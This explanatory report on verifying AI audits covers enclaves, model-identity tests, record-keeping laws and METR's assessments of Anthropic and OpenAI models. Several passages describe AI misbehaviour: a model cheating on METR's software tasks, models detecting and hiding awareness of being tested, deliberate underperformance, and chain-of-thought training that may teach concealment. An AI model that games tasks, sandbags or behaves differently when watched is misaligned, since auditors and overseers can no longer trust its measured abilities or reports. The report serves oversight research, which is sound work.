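In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, tried out an enclave with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the participants used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the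 computation. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither had trusted the enclave with anything confidential.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Google couldn't see the prompts. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a separate private set.

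Trask, Messing and colleagues admit three gaps in the proof. Running the model with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hashes, because each build includes private signing keys. Google supplied the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation, so part of the evidence that both were as described also came from Google.

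These gaps matter more to an auditor than to an evaluator who mainly wants to protect a set of prompts. Even a perfect attestation would identify only the model inside the enclave. Google would also have to attest the servers that answer customers to show that customers get the same model.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and in January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The Gemini trial doesn't reach that level because Google is in the verification path. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, work that should inform voluntary standards.

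### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

If a provider offers no attestation, an auditor can still compare outputs. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of the model and to the endpoint, the address where customers send their requests. A model's choice of words is partly random, so even identical copies will give different answers. The auditor therefore has to compare the overall pattern, or distribution, of answers.

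Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same word or piece of a word. They then calculate:

distance = average match within the trusted copy's answers + average match within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average match between the two

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. If an answer from the trusted copy also matches one from the endpoint in 20 positions on average, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If they match in only 15, it is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. The auditor compares the trusted copy with itself many times to see how large a distance can arise by chance, then sets a threshold that such distances would exceed only 5% of the time.

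The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time (the median across the versions tried), using 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A difference doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model, because honest providers choose different settings, such as the amount of randomness, and often don't publish them. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to allow for this. The company TokenRhythm Technologies developed it to catch a provider that sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each of the endpoint's answers would be if that model had written it. Different settings tend to make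 the whole batch more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for that and then counts the individual answers that still stand out.

TokenRhythm tried it on 26 ordinary endpoints that it classed as honest, and the highest false alarm rate at any of them was 6.9%. To measure detection, it built batches in which a different model had written about 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of such batches in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. A selection shows how much the result depends on the substitute:

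| Advertised model | Substitute | Requests | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | Short answers, fixed settings | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | Typical user settings | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | Typical user settings | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short answers, fixed settings | 100% | 100% |
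| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short answers, fixed settings | 89% | 100% |

The evidence from a pass can therefore range from strong to almost none. Suppose one endpoint in ten replaces 10% of its answers. In the first row, a pass with 200 requests would lower the probability that a given endpoint does this from 10% to about 7%. In the third row, a pass would not lower it.

TokenRhythm also recalibrated Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and the recalibrated test caught none of the 10% substitutions. This comparison needs some caution because TokenRhythm was adapting a competing test, which Gao and colleagues had designed to detect a change to the whole endpoint. Still, it illustrates that a test that tolerates more honest variation will usually miss more substitution.

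Sending more requests makes a model-identity test more reliable, but getting longer answers is no substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) explains that the words within one answer depend on each other, whereas separate requests are independent, so an auditor should budget by the number of requests. A small pilot can show how many the full test will need. A cooperating provider can allow a stricter check by sharing the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. According to *DiFR* (2025), this makes the output nearly predictable, so another model is much less likely to pass.

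*API-TAIL* is limited mainly by its need for the model's weights, which auditors don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT. Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples, so an auditor can compare a closed model's answers today with answers saved earlier. The comparison can reveal a change, but it can't show whether the provider replaced the model or altered a setting. It also can't show that the earlier version was the one the developer advertised.

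### When an authentic record is still misleading

The main objection to all these tools is that a false entry can be perfectly preserved. A hash chain would have kept the radiology study's two false "ok" entries exactly as the program wrote them. Ozturk and Aydiner similarly point out that a record's integrity does not prove that no entries are missing.

The objection is correct, but these tools still limit what a company can change later. If an outsider receives the last hash on the day a test ends, the company can't remove failures from that log without detection when an auditor asks about them a month later. Anything false has to be in the log from the start, before the company knows what the auditor will ask. For finding omissions, a second record from someone else, such as the supplier's count of the office assistant's test requests, is more useful than better protection for the company's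 log.

A complete and accurate log can also come from a test that doesn't represent ordinary use, for example because the model may detect that it is being tested. An auditor could verify every hash and signature on the transcripts of such a test and still not know how the model behaves when it doesn't detect one. Running the test in an enclave wouldn't help, because an enclave hides the prompts from the developer, but the model still has to process them.

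Anthropic looked for this kind of awareness when it audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. The share for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an auditor can't correct the test results for the effect.

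Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that models' awareness of being tested will become harder to detect, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour. Models have less reason to suspect a test in ordinary use, which gives auditors a reason to put more weight on logs of real use. A company may also most want to alter those logs after an incident, so a hash chain would be most valuable there, with a copy of its last hash kept outside the company.

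## Which records must companies keep and show?

An auditor can check a hash-chained log only if the company keeps one and hands it over. Rules on AI records differ on whether companies must keep logs, whether they must show them to auditors, whether documents need a date, and whether documents must identify a version of the system.

| Rule | Dates and updates | Version | Time to keep records | Outside access |
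|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Current documentation; dated and signed test reports | Required | Documentation 10 years; logs at least 6 months | Regulators; an outside assessor for some systems |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Release date; date of last update | List of public versions | 10 years, including superseded documents | EU AI Office; outside evaluators for some models |
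| California, SB 53 | Release date; yearly review of the safety framework | New report for each new or substantially modified model | 5 years for text cut from published documents | No compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Retention rules for audit results | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
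| New York City, Local Law 144 | An audit less than a year old | Only the date the employer began using the tool | Summary online until 6 months after last use | Auditor sees what the employer or vendor supplies |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most detailed record-keeping rules cover high-risk systems, such as software for hiring and credit scoring. Those rules do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

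Once the rules apply, a provider must write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system, and keep it up to date. The documentation must name the version, explain how it relates to earlier versions and describe changes over the system's life. It must also include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The pharmacy company's undated "Safety evaluation" PDF would not meet this standard. A file that did meet it could still mislead, because a version number on the cover and a date on a test report do not prove that the company tested that version.

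High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically throughout their lives. The Act defines the contents mostly by purpose, saying that the logs should help people spot risks and substantial changes and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and who verified the match. Providers of other high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must decide for themselves which events to log.

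Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but they and the organisations that use the system need only keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a candidate on 10 January 2028 and she complains in September. The test reports from before the launch will still exist, but if six months was a suitable period, the employer may have deleted the log of her application in July. An auditor could then check the provider's general claims about the tool, but not how the tool handled her application.

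Outsiders' access depends on the type of system. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. The notified body examines the documentation and can get full access to the training and test data if its task requires it. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

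Hiring software does not go through this process, because its providers assess their own compliance. The first outsider to read the documentation may therefore be a regulator, after something has gone wrong. Regulators can demand the documentation, the data and the logs, and in some circumstances the source code.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Models such as GPT and Claude come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce that part since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply.

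Developers that sign the code's transparency chapter fill in a standard form for each model, giving its name, a list of its public versions, its release date and the date the form was last updated. They must keep every version of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a developer has done this, an auditor who wants to know what it claimed in March can ask for the March form.

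The form also asks for evidence of the model's authenticity. For a downloadable model, this could be a hash of the files, which identifies the weights exactly. For a hosted model, it could be the web address of the service. That is much weaker evidence, because a provider can change what it serves at the same address, as Google did when it redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash.

The EU's AI Office can request the completed forms, and signatories share part of the information with companies that build on their models. The pharmacy company could use that information to check its supplier's general description of the model, but it would not get the supplier's logs. For models that pose a systemic risk, the code also calls for evaluations by qualified outsiders. A developer can skip these if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds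 none.

### California, New York and Illinois

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws share a core template, and California's is the oldest. The laws mainly target large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they must review it every year. They must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one.

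The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a system card or model card can serve as the report, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains for Illinois. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. The release date is useful to an auditor, but the report doesn't have to include the system prompt, the filters or a model identifier. A small change probably wouldn't require a new report either. For example, none of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 would clearly have counted as a substantial modification of the model.

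California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years. The law has no similar rule for the raw outputs of safety tests. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a developer's formal statements some legal weight, but it does not require an auditor to check them.

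*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, and it gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Until it does, the state will be able to collect companies' summaries more effectively than it can check them.

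New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Amendments in 2026 replaced this version with one that is based on California's law and is less useful to auditors.

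Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may demand any materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted ones. Redactions can hide evidence that contradicts the rest of a document.

The auditor must report on whether the developer complied with its own safety framework. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the report. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one.

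Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before every launch it will test whether the model can help with cyberattacks. The auditor could check the list of launches for a test record from before each one. If one launch has no test, the developer has broken its promise, whatever it claims in its system card. But a developer that promises little in its framework can comply fully and still have weak safeguards.

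A yearly audit suits a question like this, but not a finding about one model's refusal rate. The public will learn less than the auditor because of the redactions, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the Act also exempts certain information from freedom-of-information requests. So a customer who wants to trace a conclusion back to its records may have to rely on the auditor's word.

### New York City's bias audits

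New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers may not use software that largely makes or guides hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the pass rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The main measure is an impact ratio like HireVue's, which compares each group's result with that of the most successful group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with poor results may keep using the tool as long as it publishes them.

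The employer must also publish the tool's "distribution date", which the city's rules define as the date the employer began using the tool. Despite its name, this date may not identify the version in use. If an employer started using a tool in 2024 and the vendor replaced the underlying model in 2026, the distribution date would probably still be in 2024. The employer might also keep citing an audit of the old model until that audit was a year old.

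Under the rules, an audit should normally use historical data, meaning results from real applicants. This data may come from several employers, but an employer can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically meaningful result, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must explain why and say where the test data came from.

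Pooling can still hide a problem at one employer. Suppose nine employers together assess 4,500 men and 4,500 women, and the software passes 50% of the men and 48% of the women. A tenth employer assesses 500 of each, and the software passes 50% of the men but only 30% of the women. Its impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. In the pooled data, 2,310 of 5,000 women and 2,500 of 5,000 men pass, which gives a ratio of 0.92. The tenth employer could publish the 0.92 because it contributed its data.

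The law gives the auditor no power to demand records from an employer or vendor, and employers do not have to file the data with the city. Employers must keep the summary online until six months after they last use the tool.

Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports. The study could not establish how many of the employers without reports had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to need an audit. A missing report could mean that an employer has no such software, considers it exempt or is ignoring the law.

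In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. This reperformance revealed far more than reading the department's conclusions would have. The instances were only potential violations, though, and one company may account for several, so the result does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

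The department also relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two. That low number is poor evidence of compliance, partly because candidates often can't tell that software assessed them. People who did want to complain might not have got through, since operators at the city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools.

### The White House accord

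The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

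- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a rule about which records a company must keep or what the external auditor may see. The words "or evaluator" are also broad. They might cover a firm that only sent prompts to a model, which could not discover that a company had ignored its own alarms.

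Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts before the standards exist will have no fixed standards to audit against for the first month.

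In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them. The criticism is still sound, since HireVue's announcement showed how easily a company can present a narrow audit as a broad one. Desai's interest is a better reason to be cautious about one proposed remedy, accrediting assessors, because Schellman already sells accredited assessments.

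### What the rules leave open

States have only begun to decide who may call themselves an AI auditor. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, describes two California laws from 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups to develop standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

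Licensing can keep out auditors with no training, but it alone won't settle what a competent auditor should do, and it can't supply tests that nobody knows how to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

Many companies that need an audit rent their model from a supplier, and their auditor has no general right to see the supplier's records. New York City makes the employer responsible for having an audit, even though the vendor may hold most of the data and a third company may run the model. Under the EU code, customers get a description of the model but no record of the set-up that served them on a particular day. Contracts could fill this gap, but the standard ones Facchini reviewed do not even require suppliers to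 announce changes.

None of the rules in the table includes a general requirement to record, with each answer, the release that produced it. Without this record, an auditor may be unable to tell which system prompt or filter was in use when something went wrong, even if the company has kept every log for ten years. Australia's standard for AI in government comes closer. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* requires agencies to make their AI systems auditable from end to end, and suggests that logs record the system version, any change to how the system operates, who made the change, on whose authority and why. But it says only that logging "may include" these details, and the standard applies only to government agencies.

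## When is a summary or a company's statement enough?

Even when a company has kept every log, an auditor will seldom get to read them all, sometimes for good reasons. The pharmacy company's logs contain what customers told the chatbot about their illnesses, and those customers never agreed to let an auditor read it. There may also be too many logs to read. If the company holds a million conversations and each takes a minute to read, one person would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years.

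Developers of frontier models have more to protect. Brundage and colleagues list model weights, training data, internal tools and security documents among the things that could leak during an audit. Rival developers may also share an auditor, who could reveal one company's secrets to another. A full account of the attacks that get past a model's filters would help attackers as much as auditors.

Auditors also often have little time. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had ten business days of API access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). Nobody could have checked the records of the model's whole training in that time.

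The objection to summaries is that the writer decides what the auditor can find. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

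Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. Five had first given other answers, as Anthropic disclosed, and the company contacted them to clarify. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five never answered the question directly. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no answer. "Below 50%" was also the lowest option on the form, so an employee who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

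Both sides accept that the public can't see everything. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits than developers allow today, but they still think many details should stay confidential. The two sides disagree about who chooses the evidence. Privacy, trade secrets and security justify controlling where an auditor reads and what the auditor publishes, but they don't require the company to choose the evidence. If there are too many logs to read, the auditor can pick a sample. Cost and speed are the only real reasons to take the company's word, and they are strongest when a mistake would do little harm.

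### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit and what the auditor had to assume. They consider their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | What it can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
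| 2 (moderate) | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
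| 3 (high) | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year |

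They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under some standards in other fields, a level 1 engagement would not count as an audit.

Suppose a developer says, "Before release, we tested whether the model could carry out a cyberattack without human help, and it could not." This statement contains several claims, and the evidence supporting them would differ between the two lower levels.

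| Part of the claim | Evidence at level 1 | Evidence at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | The auditor's own tests, with the filters switched off | Longer and more varied tests, plus a rerun of some of the company's own |
| The model isn't hiding the ability | A statement from the company about how it trained the model | An examination of the model's internals for signs of deliberate underperformance |
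| The company tested it before release | The company's test report | Test logs, the release checklist, decision records and interviews |
| The tested model is the one on sale | A statement from the company | A statistical comparison of the two |

At level 1, the auditor could conclude only that three weeks of testing through the API had produced no evidence of the ability. The value of that finding depends on how hard the auditor tried to elicit the ability. OpenAI likewise warns in its guidance on outside evaluations that a standard harness can understate what a model can do. At level 2, the auditor could add that the company finished its tests before the release and that they gave the results it reported.

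On these estimates, moving from level 1 to level 2 costs at least another $400,000. For that price, the auditor learns whether the company did what it said with this model. Neither level would reveal a second, more dangerous model that the company had not mentioned.

### What METR took on trust

METR's published work mostly resembles level 1, with some elements of level 2. It is useful here because METR usually reports which parts of a conclusion depend on the developer's word.

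In summer 2025, METR spent three weeks testing gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes. But METR had not used rigorous countermeasures against the model underperforming on purpose, so it asked OpenAI about the assumptions behind METR's assessment. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card summarises some of the answers. The company asserted that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

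In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says these answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and survive outside human control. Readers could not judge the answers in full. Sato, a METR employee, said in a forum comment that METR had redacted further details and specific wording of the checklist from its report, and that the redactions did not affect its conclusions.

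METR was more explicit that November, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It matched each assumption with OpenAI's assurance in a table and wrote underneath, "We have not independently verified these statements". This is good practice for any auditor because, if an assurance later turns out to be false, readers can see which part of the conclusion depended on it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR sent Anthropic a similar checklist, then went further by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could also approach other employees in private. METR had managed only one interview by the time it published the review. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, but it is very little evidence about a whole company.

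Asking for details was more productive. One question was about how much training had rewarded or punished what the model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such training may teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the amount had been negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. A company can make a false statement in good faith because nobody there has checked, and an auditor who doesn't ask a follow-up question is unlikely to find out.

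Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into one model than another, but METR could not directly verify them.

### When the conclusion rests on other evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but it considered the evidence in the February 2026 report inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It relied instead on its own tests, and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR also reviewed the danger that the same model might act against its developer's interests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

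Evidence from public use is valuable because the company doesn't write it. But it exists only after a release, so it can't justify the decision to release the model. If a company uses a model only internally, the public will have nothing to report at all.

In June 2026, METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol relied more on test scores from OpenAI because METR's own measurement was weak. METR (2026) found that the model cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. If METR counted the cheating as failure, the model had an even chance of completing tasks of about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate beyond 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of the long-term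 trend in AI progress and partly because of the scores OpenAI had shared from other tests.

### Redactions and vetoes

METR judges a developer's redactions by four criteria: their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text matters to any disagreement METR has with the report. In the 2025 pilot, METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions. METR read the hidden passages and reported that they had little influence on its conclusions, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one.

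METR had more access for the newest assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), than for earlier ones, but readers got less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions protected confidential information that could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

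Readers of that assessment depend on METR's judgement much as METR depended on OpenAI's answers about GPT-5. This is better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But a second expert might interpret the same evidence differently, and only someone with METR's access could examine it.

Developers have also had power over whether METR's findings are published. Anthropic could veto publication of the May 2026 review, but it did not do so and redacted nothing. It could also edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, though METR approved the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the Sol report. METR and OpenAI informally understood this to be a check for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions as a result. But METR warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public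 information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

A veto weakens even the favourable reports, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones it stopped. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for these assessments, which removes one motive for leniency. But it depends on developers for access, and they give it free use of their models. An arrangement like the one for the October 2026 assessment is more transparent, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

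### Reading records without taking them away

Companies can often protect their secrets while still showing auditors the records instead of a summary. When two firms discuss a merger, their advisers may read sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated place or computer system that nothing leaves without permission. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI audits, with auditors working at the company's offices or on devices the company monitors.

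In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the access as equivalent to an employee's. Auditors on site can follow a lead from one file to the next, which they can't do with documents the company has prepared. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Tests are difficult to repeat if the evidence never leaves the building, so auditors should at least record which files they read, with their hashes, to help a later auditor find them.

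Auditors must also keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reassures developers, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to challenge a mistaken reading of the evidence.

Letting the auditor choose a sample of conversation logs solves most of the volume problem and some of the privacy problem. The pharmacy company could give its auditor a list of conversation numbers without any text. The auditor would pick 300 at random, and the company would remove names and addresses before the auditor read them. Reading them at a minute each would take five hours. If all 300 were clean, the failure rate would probably be below 1%. If the company removed personal details before the auditor chose the sample, it could remove awkward conversations as well. The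 auditor also needs to check that the list is complete.

Secure enclaves, like the one in the Gemini trial, are better suited to running tests than to reading documents. For records too sensitive for any outsider to see, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse them and pass on only the results. The auditor would again be relying on a summary, with all the weaknesses of AI-written summaries, but could at least choose the questions.

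### What to conclude when a company refuses

Financial auditors have established rules for missing evidence. Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor whose client restricts the work first asks the client to lift the restriction. If the client won't, and the missing evidence could hide a material error in one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the error could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor withdraws or issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor can't form an opinion. The auditor needs evidence that the accounts are wrong to give an adverse opinion, which states that they are. The American standard, AS 3105, has the same three kinds of opinion.

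The same distinctions work for an AI audit. Suppose a developer claims that it tested all ten of its releases for dangerous abilities before launch:

- If it shows good records for nine and refuses to show the tenth, the auditor can confirm the claim for nine releases and state that the tenth is unverified.
- If it refuses to show any, the auditor should report that there is no basis for a conclusion.
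- If the records show that it launched one release without a test, the claim is false.

These standards tell auditors to limit or withhold an opinion when records are missing. Brundage and colleagues go further and favour adverse inferences, which means assuming that the missing records are bad. A refusal to show records is stronger evidence of a false claim when fewer honest companies refuse. Suppose one company in ten makes a false claim, and 80% of those refuse to show their records, but so do 20% of the honest ones, because they fear leaks. A refusal then raises the probability that a claim is false from 10% to about 31%. If the auditor offers to read the records on site, and only 5% of honest companies still refuse but 80% of the others do, a refusal raises it to 64%.

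An auditor should therefore offer the company a safer way to show its records before inferring anything from a refusal, and should describe the offer in the report. Even at 64%, the auditor should conclude only that the claim is unverified and that the company declined a reasonable way to prove it. A reader deciding whether to buy the product can treat that as a reason not to.

### How much can a summary carry?

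An auditor should rely less on a company's summary when the stakes are higher or the company has more to gain from a particular answer. The auditor can accept the pharmacy company's statement that its chatbot works in Polish, because an error would do little harm and customers would soon notice it. An error in the customer satisfaction score of 4.8 out of 5 would also do little harm, but the company has a reason to inflate the score, so the auditor should recalculate it from a sample of the ratings. The auditor should also check the name of the model behind the chatbot against the supplier's log. The company has little reason to lie about the name, but the rest of the audit depends on it, and the check takes only a few minutes.

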